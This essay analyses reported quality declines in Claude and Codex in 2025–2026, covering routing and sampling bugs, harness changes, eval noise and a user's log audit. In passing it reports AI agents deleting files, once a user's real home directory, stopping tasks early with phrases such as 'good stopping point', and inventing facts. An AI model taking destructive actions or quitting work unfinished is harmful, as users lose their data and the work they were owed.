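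On 30 August, someone using Sonnet 4 directly through Anthropic could have encountered the routing error, the corrupted output and perhaps the missing token. A company using it through Google's cloud was very unlikely to encounter any of them, since the routing error affected fewer than four in a million requests there. One such customer, who wrote on Hacker News that they had never noticed any degradation, was probably right, as were many of the people who complained.

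The order of events was also confusing. Anthropic reversed the change to Opus 4.1 on 28 August, and the next day complaints surged because of the new load balancing. Anyone who assumed a single cause would have thought the repair had failed.

Even users of the same model on the same service had different experiences, because the routing was "sticky". Once a long-context server had answered a request, it was likely to get the follow-up requests too. In an invented example, 1,000 users each send 50 requests, and 400 of these requests (0.8%) go to the wrong servers. If each request is routed independently at random, about 330 users encounter the fault, most of them only once. If instead each user has five conversations of ten requests, and each conversation stays on the server where it began, the average quality is the same, but only about 40 users encounter the fault, and each typically gets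 ten bad answers in a row.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Readers on Hacker News disagreed about how serious this was. One argued that a single degraded message is basically nothing and that the problem was much smaller than the online complaints implied. Another called 30% a huge bug. Anthropic did not publish how many bad messages each person received, so the figure isn't enough to settle the disagreement.

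### The suspicion of deliberate throttling

Many users believed that Anthropic was making the models worse on purpose to save money or computing capacity. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by a paying customer, links the decline to usage limits that Anthropic introduced for Claude Code on 28 August. The customer suspected that the company had either damaged the product by rushing out the limits, or degraded it deliberately to manage demand and then lied.

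The customer also complained that Opus 4.1 had lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words and contradicted itself. The corrupted output might explain this if the incident happened in the last week of August. But models also lose track of long documents when nothing is wrong with the servers, so this is weak evidence of a fault.

*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of its status updates, includes a 9 September statement that the company never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic repeats this in the postmortem and says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check the denial directly, but the details fit it fairly well. Neither sending short requests to servers set up for million-token texts nor inserting Thai into English answers looks like a deliberate way to save money.

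If Anthropic's account is true, the users who blamed cost-cutting were wrong about the company's intention, but efficiency measures did contribute to the faults. The corrupted output came from a performance optimization, and Anthropic used approximate top-k because it was faster. In its notice of 29 August, the company acknowledged that it often changes its software to improve efficiency, intending to keep the quality the same.

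Other problems that summer made throttling easier to believe. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, who apologized for a "rough summer" and mentioned capacity and reliability problems for much of July and August. Willison (2025), in *Model output quality*, notes that the trouble coincided with the release of GPT-5, which he considered competitive with Claude for writing code. Users who had just tried GPT-5 may have become less patient with Claude's ordinary mistakes.

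Before Anthropic's first notice, there were reasonable grounds to doubt the complaints. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison called the notice remarkable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, and because Anthropic had emphasized that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. That assurance didn't rule out faults in the software around the weights.

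### A partial fault in an average score

The evaluations missed the decline partly because so few requests were affected. As an illustration, suppose that an answer from the wrong kind of server succeeds 20 percentage points less often than a normal one. Anthropic has not published the real loss. The average success rate then falls by the share of affected requests multiplied by 20 points:

- at 0.8% of requests: 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points
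- at 16% of requests: 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points

Whether an evaluation can detect such a drop depends on its sampling noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of a pass-or-fail evaluation, which is roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the model's true success rate. For n independent questions and a score of s it is √(s(1 − s)/n). With 500 questions and a score of 70%, this gives

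√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 points

A drop of 0.16 points is less than one question out of 500, so a 500-question evaluation could not have detected the routing error in early August, and a pass was almost no evidence that users' complaints were wrong. Even the drop of 3.2 points in the worst hour is only about one and a half standard errors, and the uncertainty is larger when engineers compare two separate runs. An evaluation that ran all day would also have averaged the worst hour with better ones.

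Asking the same questions each time removes the variation caused by question selection, but a lot of noise remains. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave 500 programming tasks to three open-weight models, using two harnesses and two settings for output randomness. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one set, the model Devstral-2 scored between 61.8% and 65.0%, a spread of 3.2 points, which happens to equal the illustrative drop in Claude's worst hour. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small early differences led to quite different solutions.

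Such noise also affects other models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that scores on a programming benchmark differed by 6 points when only the computing power and memory allowed by the test environment changed. The company advises being sceptical of differences of less than 3 points between models unless the tests used the same setup.

The illustration also helps explain why Anthropic at first had difficulty telling the complaints from normal feedback. If Claude normally fails 30% of the time, the early fault raises this to 30.16%. Only about one bad answer in 190 is then due to the fault, rising to about one in ten in the worst hour, so most of the bad answers people saw would have been ordinary failures. The complaints could still be well founded, because sticky routing concentrated the damage on some people, who could notice a real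 change in their own work.

This assumes that the evaluation's questions went through the same routing as customers' requests. If Anthropic ran them on separate servers, the share of misrouted questions may have been zero, and adding more questions would not have helped. Anthropic does not say in its postmortem exactly where the evaluations ran, but it promises to run them continuously on "true production systems" to catch errors like this one. In later work on noise, Anthropic points out that a company can run its evaluations on dedicated hardware to protect them from fluctuations in traffic. This gives steadier scores, but it would also hide a fault in how the company routes real traffic.

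### Recovered mistakes and private conversations

Anthropic says another reason its evaluations looked good is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a wrong token may break a line of code, but the model can run the program, read the error message and correct the line. An evaluation that checks only whether the finished program works will count this as a success. The user still gets worse service, because they wait longer and see the model make a foolish error, but the score does not measure either problem.

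Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers may read real conversations to look for such errors, particularly conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protected users but kept engineers from seeing many of the answers people were complaining about. The limits matter most for an erratic fault like the missing token, because repeating the prompt may not reproduce the bad answer.

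Users can let engineers read a conversation by reporting it, either with the thumbs-down button or with the /bug command in Claude Code. One Hacker News reader understood that submitting a rating meant agreeing to share the whole conversation, which someone working on confidential code may be unwilling to do. The conversations engineers can read are therefore an unrepresentative sample, which may show what a fault looks like but does not reliably show how common it is.

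Letting staff read more conversations would probably have sped up the diagnosis, but it would have reduced the privacy of millions of people to find faults that affected a minority of requests. Anthropic doesn't say how much its privacy rules delayed the diagnosis. A program can find some faults without anybody reading the conversations, for example by looking for Thai characters in answers to English questions. This doesn't work for a fault that only makes answers a little less intelligent, because the program has no distinctive text to search for.

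Anthropic also had no good way to connect complaints to its own recent changes. When negative reports spiked on 29 August, engineers did not immediately suspect the load balancing change they had made that day, which they regarded as routine. Comparing a list of recent changes with a daily count of complaints would at least have given them reason to suspect it, and would not have required access to private conversations.

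### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic promised to evaluate the production system and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software. It added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and planned tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy. It also replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved more of the calculations to 32 bits.

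InfoQ quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of software directly. He objected that Anthropic's main response was to rely even more on evaluations. He has a point, because a test comparing the approximate list of tokens with an exact one could have exposed the missing token without the noise of a 500-question benchmark. But the test would have had to cover the right batch sizes and model configurations, and it might still have passed in isolation because the fault depended on the surrounding operations. Unit tests of token selection would also have missed the routing error, which only a check on real traffic could find.

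Anthropic has said elsewhere that teams without evaluations are "flying blind" when users report that a product feels worse, because they can't tell a regression from noise. In August 2025 it had evaluations but still had much the same difficulty. It now asks users for specific descriptions of changes and examples of unexpected behaviour, which it says helped isolate the faults.

Anthropic reversed some suspect changes before it had proof of a fault. It confirmed the missing token only in Haiku 3.5. On 12 September it also reversed the change on Opus 3, where user reports were consistent with the fault. The evidence was weaker still for Sonnet 4, which the status update of 9 September had listed among the affected models. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on it after an extensive investigation, but they reversed the change there as well.

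This was a sensible decision. Engineers had found during the investigation that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow, so abandoning the approximate version would lose only a little efficiency, even if Sonnet 4 didn't have the fault. If it did, users were getting worse answers for as long as the change stayed in place.

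## Codex in October 2025: an investigation that found no single cause

OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads a user's project, edits the files and runs commands, with a language model choosing each step. People use it in a browser, inside a code editor, or from a terminal through the Codex CLI (command-line interface). On 15 September 2025 OpenAI gave it a new model, GPT-5-Codex, and over the next few weeks more and more users said publicly that Codex had got worse.

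*Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, is typical. The user who started the thread had used the web version since its release and considered it outstanding until about mid-September. Since then, they wrote, Codex had hung or given up on roughly two-thirds of tasks. Others in the thread agreed that Codex was worse but disagreed about when the decline began, dating it to GPT-5, to GPT-5.1, or to the period after o3, an older model.

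OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a decline in its staff's use of Codex or in its main product measures. Tibo explains that the company investigated anyway because the team did not understand the reports well, and it assigned some of its best engineers full time. This was a sensible response to weak evidence, because staff may not work the way customers do, and the faults in Claude that summer had shown that a real decline could escape a company's usual checks.

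### A week of testing explanations

OpenAI announced its plan a week before it published the results. It moved all its employees, including those outside the Codex team, to the setup that customers used. (A difference between employee and customer setups would matter at Anthropic the following spring.) It also ran extra evaluations on its combinations of server clusters and hardware.

Engineers then simplified the system by removing more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off without a new release, and began removing 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. Most of these never occur, but nobody can thoroughly test even the likely ones. Removing flags also changed the system under investigation, however. If the complaints had stopped that week, OpenAI would have had trouble identifying which removal was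 responsible.

A small squad with no other duties spent Monday to Friday thinking of possible causes and testing them one at a time, until it had either rejected each cause or fixed what it found.

### Complaints that identify a machine

The most useful new tool was an improved /feedback command, which OpenAI released in version 0.50 of the CLI. Users could mark a session as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and add a description. Engineers could then trace the conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that ran the model. They were soon sorting more than 100 issues a day.

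An invented example shows why OpenAI wanted many reports. Suppose users mark 30% of sessions on newer machines as bad, and 45 out of 100 sessions on one older type. If the older machines were no worse, the standard error for 100 reports would be about 4.6 percentage points, so a 15-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten reports from the older machines, the standard error would be about 14 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Letting users report good results also helps, because counting only bad results would make the busiest machines look the worst.

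As with Claude, the people who send feedback are not a random sample, and engineers can compare only the details that the system records. In the forum thread, one user for whom Codex worked very well asked the others which version of the product and which model they used, whether it hung or produced bad code, how large the project was, and how they wrote their instructions. These were good diagnostic questions, even though the same user suspected that the people complaining didn't know what they were doing.

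A few reports may be enough when they describe a definite event. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a "handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI found that this happened most often when Codex had full access to the computer without protective restrictions. The model tried to redefine the user's home directory as a temporary one, then deleted the real one by mistake.

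### What the squad found

Codex did slightly worse in evaluations on some older hardware. OpenAI had also built statistical models of hourly user retention (whether people kept using Codex) with seven factors, including the hardware, CLI version, time of day and subscription plan. These models gave some support to the finding about older hardware, but alone they would have been weak evidence. If all seven factors were irrelevant and independent, and each had a 5% chance of appearing to matter, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence because the evaluations tested the hardware directly. OpenAI stopped using the older machines.

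A more widespread problem was compaction. When a session has nearly filled the model's context window, Codex has the model summarize the conversation, clears the window and starts again from the summary. Details can get lost, and in a very long session the model may end up summarizing a summary. In evaluations, performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. OpenAI changed the software to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

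The squad also found a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens that were unusual for the model, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-answer. In Tibo's example, an explanation of some code changes from English to Korean. The symptom resembles the Thai words in Claude's answers, but the cause was different. OpenAI believes the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

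The investigation also found that when the model failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could lose the user's work if something interrupted it halfway. In a few of the sessions that users reported as slow, the model kept retrying commands with longer and longer time limits. OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be very persistent.

### What OpenAI ruled out

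Evaluations found no decline from two months of prompt changes, and none with web search switched on. Engineers reviewed more than 100 changes to the Responses API, which converts requests into tokens for the model and converts its output back. They also compared the exact tokens that different versions sent to the model over several months. The only difference they mention is two extra newlines around the description of the model's tools, which they concluded did not affect performance.

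How much this rules out depends on the evaluations, and OpenAI published neither the scores nor the number of tasks. A typical set of 500 tasks could easily miss a drop of one percentage point.

The comparison of CLI versions also has a gap. OpenAI tested every version from 0.40 onward and found no decline, but its *Changelog* shows that GPT-5-Codex and automatic compaction arrived together on 15 September, when the current release was 0.36. If Codex got worse that day, as the first user in the forum thread thought, every version OpenAI tested was released after the decline. Tibo also doesn't report comparing GPT-5-Codex with the model that users had before it. The evaluations are therefore better evidence against a decline during October than against one in mid-September.

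### More complicated projects and setups

A rival explanation is that Codex stayed much the same while people gave it harder work. Tibo reports that session length had held fairly steady but users were connecting more external tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of giving a model access to other software. Based on its evaluations, OpenAI recommends simple setups and short, focused conversations.

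An unchanged agent can also seem worse as a project grows. The user who opened the forum thread claimed to have written more than 300,000 lines of code with Codex in August, and more than a month later could not isolate one persistent bug. Finding a bug in that much code is harder than writing the first few thousand lines. But the same user thought GPT-5 worked better in other companies' coding agents than in Codex. Project size would not explain that difference if they had tried both on the same project, but the post doesn't describe such a comparison.

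Someone who had kept a copy of a project from August could have tested whether the project's growth was the cause by rerunning an old task several times in Codex with the old setup. If Codex did as well as before, growth would become a much more likely explanation. OpenAI could run similar tests, but it couldn't recreate every customer's project.

Even if this explanation is right, the product may be partly at fault. OpenAI offered compaction so that people could continue long sessions without starting again, and Tibo acknowledges that new features had encouraged some of the changes in how people used Codex. A user who continues a long session this way and gets worse answers has reason to complain, even if every component works as intended.

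### Whether small causes add up

Whether the combination of causes that OpenAI suggested could amount to a real decline is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures except for the 0.25%, that:

- older hardware handles 10% of sessions and lowers their success rate by 2 points, which costs 0.2 points on average;
- sessions with repeated compaction rise from 10% to 20% of the total and succeed 10 points less often, which costs another 1 point;
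- language switching ruins every one of the 0.25% of sessions it affects, which costs at most 0.25 points.

The total is 1.45 points, so small causes can add up to a real loss. But a problem explains a decline only if it is new or growing. If the older machines had handled the same tenth of sessions all summer, they would have made Codex slightly worse throughout, which would not explain why people noticed a change in September. Tibo reports an increase over time for compaction and for the use of external tools, but not for the other problems. Compaction is therefore the best-supported contributing cause, though OpenAI did not publish the size of its effect.

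The average also hides large differences between users. In the example, a user who moved from short sessions to very long ones would lose 10 points, and would be right to say that Codex had become less reliable for them. But none of the failure rates in the example is close to two-thirds, so either the user who reported that figure had another problem or the estimate was too high.

### The fault that Fitch found

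A fault that the squad had missed came to light in January 2026. John Zachary Fitch, a developer outside OpenAI, describes it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. On 1 October 2025 OpenAI had released version 0.43 of the CLI, which deleted certain environment variables when Codex started. Environment variables are settings that a program receives from the system and passes on to any program it starts. The deletion was a new security measure, since attackers can use the deleted variables to insert their own code.

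LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on a Mac ordinarily list the folders where a program should look for shared libraries, the ready-made code it needs to run. Without the list, a scientific program that Codex started might find a slower mathematics library, or fail to find the graphics chip's software and use the computer's main processor instead. It would usually still give the right answer, without an error message, but take much longer. People whose libraries were in standard locations would notice no difference.

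Fitch's test printed the variables in an ordinary terminal and then from a program started by Codex. On an affected computer, the first command showed the list of folders and the second showed nothing. Unlike a benchmark score, this result has no sampling noise.

Fitch reported the fault on 8 January on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes the CLI's code, and OpenAI approved a fix the next day. In the release notes for version 0.80, OpenAI confirms that the missing variables had made some programs more than ten times slower, especially those using graphics chips, and thanks Fitch for the investigation. In the note attached to the fix, OpenAI also cites a second GitHub report about the variables and says it had originally added the measure as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known security problem.

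Other parts of Fitch's account have less support. He timed a mathematical calculation at about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 without it, a factor of 11.3. For programs using graphics chips, he claims slowdowns of 100 to 300 times but gives no timings. OpenAI's "10x+" is consistent with the factor of 11.3, but the release notes refer to his report for the explanation, so it may not be an independent measurement. He writes that OpenAI's team investigated "for weeks", whereas Tibo describes a squad that worked from Monday to Friday. He also claims to have "shipped the upstream fix", but OpenAI lists another developer as its author. The page is partly an advertisement to recruiters, which may explain the emphasis.

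### Why the October search missed it

OpenAI's October evaluations had included version 0.43 and later versions, but presumably the tasks did not depend on libraries in unusual places, so the fault did not affect them. OpenAI's speed checks measured its own servers, while the slow programs ran on the customer's computer. The new /feedback reports began with version 0.50, and every version from 0.43 to 0.79 had the fault, so OpenAI could not use them to compare versions with and without it.

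The deletion also happened before Codex started logging, so the logs did not record it. The code that OpenAI removed shows that the company's developers had deliberately skipped the measure in debug builds, the versions programmers use to look for faults. An engineer investigating with one would have found the variables in place.

The squad may have seen a symptom of the missing variables. In a few sessions, OpenAI found the model retrying programs with longer time limits, and attributed this to the model's persistence. A program that takes eleven times as long could exceed its time limit and lead a persistent model to do the same. But no published evidence connects those sessions to the missing variables, and ordinary slow programs would also cause such retries.

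### What "no conclusive large issue" means

Tibo said the team had found no "conclusive large issue that would explain a consistent degradation of Codex over time". Fitch's discovery doesn't contradict this, because the fault was severe for some people but did not affect most users. It also began about two weeks after the date given in the first forum complaint, and it was in the CLI, while that complaint was about the web version. The fault may therefore have added to the complaints in October, but it can't have started them.

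Like a passed test, a failed search is weak evidence against faults that it was unlikely to find. Suppose that before the investigation there was a 50% chance of a single fault affecting nearly everyone, and that a week's work would find such a fault nine times out of ten. After the search fails, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

Now suppose there was also a 50% chance of a severe fault limited to unusual setups, and that the same work would find one of those only one time in ten. The probability after the search is then

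(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

These figures are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. A reader in October 2025 could reasonably have become much more doubtful that one fault was harming every Codex user, but still had little reason to tell a particular customer with specialized software that nothing was wrong.

OpenAI set up a permanent team to continue studying how Codex performed in real use, and on 6 November it updated the model to edit files more reliably and take fewer destructive actions. On 24 November it announced a fix for another problem. By chance, some customers had several requests in a row miss the cache, a store of earlier work that the servers can reuse, so they got much less use out of their allowance.

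## Claude Code in spring 2026: a user's logs against the company's tests

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's rival to Codex, began to complain that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic started investigating early that month, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem. Its postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the decline to three changes in the harness. About three weeks before the postmortem, a customer had published an analysis of thousands of sessions that gave a different explanation. She was right that the tool had got worse, but much of the decline in her data came before the first of the three changes.

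### A lower default for reasoning

The effort setting in Claude Code influences how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. Anthropic set the default to high when it added Opus 4.6 in February, then lowered it to medium on 4 March to shorten waits. Anthropic knew from its tests that this would make results slightly worse, and accepted that.

As with Codex, the average may have hidden a much larger loss for some users, in this case those with the hardest work. For illustration, if the success rate drops by half a percentage point on 95% of tasks and by 20 points on the hardest 5%, the average drops by only about 1.5 points. The postmortem gives no scores by difficulty.

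Anthropic announced the change in its release note for version 2.1.68, which called medium effort the "sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" for Max and Team subscribers, and a dialog in the program explained the reasons. This made the cause fairly easy to find. In *Claude Code Defaults to Medium Effort Now. Here's How to Fix It*, Chaban (2026) describes a week in which "something felt off". Plans were shallower, and the tool missed cases he would normally catch in review. By 12 March he had traced this to the new default and published a 30-second fix.

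Other people missed the announcement. One Hacker News user learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and lost about a day's work. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible selector, but most users stayed on medium, perhaps because they were content with it or because they ignored the notices.

Because of these announcements, the change was on balance a disclosed trade-off that Anthropic misjudged, not a malfunction. The case for calling it a malfunction is stronger for customers who relied on the February version and never saw the notice. Even those who read the dialog couldn't tell from it how much worse the results on their own hardest tasks would get. Anthropic repeats in the postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, but here it knowingly accepted slightly worse results.

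Anthropic says it reversed the change on 7 April. According to Claude Code's release notes, that day's version restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for those paying through an API key or a cloud provider. For individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did not rise from medium to high until version 2.1.117, one version after the release that, according to the postmortem, had resolved all three issues. Individual subscribers who still found the tool weak in mid-April may therefore have had good reason.

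### Reasoning that disappeared

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation with each request, and Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy until the conversation has been inactive for an hour. 6keZbCECT2uB, a Hacker News user, asked why this should affect the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered that a user returning to a 900,000-token conversation would use up a large part of their allowance with one message. Anthropic had tried advice on social media and tips in the program, then experimented with removing old messages, old tool results or old reasoning, and found that removing the reasoning worked best.

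A change to Claude Code on 26 March was meant to save tokens by deleting older reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If Claude had decided not to edit a settings file because another program depended on it, a few turns later it could still see what it had edited, but not why it had left that file alone. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

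The code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff. The bug was then hard to reproduce for two reasons. A server-side experiment with message queuing was running only for employees. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the public build. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers had the same display change, so the share of affected sessions is unknown.

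The bug also required a session that had been idle for over an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. That may be accurate for tests, since there is little reason to make an automated test wait an hour, but many customers return to sessions they have left idle that long. Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

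Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. The release notes for that day's version list dozens of fixes but not this one. They list two other bugs that could make Claude lose context in a resumed session, one of which could connect it to an unrelated conversation. A customer who resumed an old session in early April and found Claude confused could have encountered any of the three bugs.

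Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to the other relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which change to examine, and they don't report how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged.

### An instruction to be brief

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. To limit this, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that allowed at most 25 words between tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file) and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and on 16 April the company released the instruction together with the new model. Users who disliked the results could easily conclude that Opus 4.7 was worse, even if the instruction was the cause.

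During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the length limits in place, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April. The earlier tests had run long enough but had not covered the right tasks.

The 3% figure is moderately good evidence, because the drop appeared in two models and only one line of the prompt differed. A drop in one evaluation out of many could still be due to chance, and Anthropic gives neither the number of evaluations nor the number of tasks in each. But the company didn't need to be certain, since removing the line had little downside.

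InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who claimed that the instructions were still there after the withdrawal. The user had written a script to counteract them, along with several other habits, and found that the output improved. Because the script changed several things at once, the improvement cannot show which change helped, though InfoQ takes it as support for Anthropic's diagnosis.

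### Laurenzo's audit

In early April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, opened issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub issue tracker. In the title she called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that the decline began in February and that her group had searched months of logs for the reason. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports her saying that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences.

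The attached report also exists separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The logs appear to come mainly from one engineer, who had Claude Opus 4.6 analyze them and write the report. They cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Claude read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

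The engineer had also written an automatic check, called a stop hook, that ran whenever Claude tried to finish. It searched Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue", and made Claude continue if it found one. The check caught 173 violations in the 17 days after 8 March, about ten a day, and none before.

These records are much better evidence than a general impression. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the theory that Claude had not declined and people had just got used to something that once felt magical. Rising expectations could explain why users interrupted Claude more often, but not why Claude read fewer files.

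### Weak points in the data

The figure of zero violations is the least reliable. The engineer added each phrase to the check after an incident where Claude had used it, so the finished check did not exist before the trouble began. Nothing in the report indicates that he ran the finished list on the saved February conversations, which would have been a fair comparison.

The workload had also grown. The logs contain 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, when the engineer went from at most three simultaneous sessions to ten or more. At the average March rate of one violation per 690 requests, February would have produced about two violations, so a count of zero would not be very surprising.

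The same problem affects the comparison of file reads, though less severely, since more work alone doesn't raise a ratio. The report's percentages imply that the good period included only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the bad one. Claude had accidentally deleted most of the January logs that would have given a firmer baseline. The new projects may also have needed less reading, for instance if Claude was writing more new code.

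Claude wrote the analysis, which is another reason to read it with care. The daily counts of violations add up to 176 and the counts by type to 149, but the stated total is 173. These errors don't affect the main findings, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables closely.

### Cherny's objection

The report's main explanation is that Anthropic had reduced the model's reasoning and then hidden the reduction. Between 5 and 12 March the reasoning text disappeared from the logs. Cherny replied on GitHub and copied his answer to Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that the setting responsible hid the text from the screen without changing how much the model reasoned. He suggested that an analyst working from saved conversations might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

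To avoid this mistake, the report had estimated the length of each block of hidden reasoning from its signature, a string of characters that remains in the logs when the text does not. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, found a 600-character signature beside an empty block and explains that it contains the reasoning in encrypted form. In 7,146 blocks that still had text, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

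The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, when all the text was still visible, so Cherny's objection cannot explain that fall. The objection is stronger for March, because the relation between signature and text might have changed once Anthropic began hiding the text. But the March estimates add little to the report's case, because they stay at around 600 characters and show no further drop after Anthropic lowered the effort setting.

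Cherny accepted that two other changes could have affected reasoning. One was the lower effort setting. The other was adaptive thinking, which came with Opus 4.6 and which he dates to 9 February. It lets the model determine how long to reason, whereas earlier versions had a fixed budget. This change matches the February decline better. Because it coincided with a new model, the "good" period may consist largely of work by an older one.

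### What the three changes explain

The weekly figures show the difficulty of fitting Laurenzo's data to the postmortem.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Known changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort; reasoning text begins to disappear |
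| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug that deletes reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The ratio had fallen by more than half before 4 March, so none of Anthropic's three changes can explain most of the decline. The lower effort setting could explain the smaller fall in March and the increase in edits to unread files. The setting changed within days of the text being hidden, which is probably why the report found a close match between hidden text and bad results.

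The bug of 26 March could explain why some measures got worse again at the end of the month. From 24 March, interruptions rose to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, and Claude contradicted itself in its answers more often. However, the logs cover less than a week of this bug, and the report doesn't show which sessions had been idle for an hour. The length instruction can't explain these changes, because the logs end two weeks before Anthropic introduced it.

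The possible causes of the February decline are adaptive thinking, other differences between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, and the engineer's new way of working. Some evidence supports adaptive thinking. In the same discussion, Cherny read five conversations from another dissatisfied user, all with high effort on every request. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, and had been correct in the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny said his team was investigating and suggested switching adaptive thinking off in the meantime. The user did so and still got poor results, while another user reported a huge improvement. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking as a cause.

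People also complained about Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a separate coding tool with its own harness. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, a Cursor forum thread that links to Laurenzo's issue, one user describes buggy code and unfinished plans. According to the reply, Cursor's default effort is high. The three changes to Claude Code can't have caused that user's problems, which may have come from the model, Cursor or bad luck.

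The report's weakest argument is that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Its first test contradicted this. After the text disappeared, the median signature was 17.7% shorter outside working hours, when one would expect more spare capacity. The report then cited greater variation between hours, with the highest hourly median 8.8 times the lowest, up from 2.6 times before. But the new maximum comes from an hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio is again about 2.6.

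Laurenzo was therefore right that Claude Code had become worse at complex work by March, which was the most important point, and probably right that less reasoning was part of the cause. Her data do not support the claims that hiding the text caused the decline or that reasoning depended on server load.

### The response

Cherny's reply was polite and detailed, but somebody then closed the issue, and several Hacker News users took the closure as a denial. He had explained two deliberate changes, but a third, accidental change, the bug that deleted reasoning, was still harming users when he replied.

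The company's later statements were harder to defend. Axios asked Anthropic about the complaints on 16 April, six days after the company had fixed the bug. According to Axios, Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post by Cherny about the effort setting and denied that its changes were related to a shortage of computing power. Axios reported no comment from the company about the bug. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and several said they felt "gaslit". One developer complained that the episode had made people question the quality of their own work.

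Many people still suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but that the problems had specific technical causes. Efficiency was a factor, as it was in the server faults of 2025, since all three changes reduced waiting or token use. That is not evidence of a secret policy, because using fewer tokens also meant that customers reached their usage limits later, and Anthropic had announced the change that most clearly reduced reasoning.

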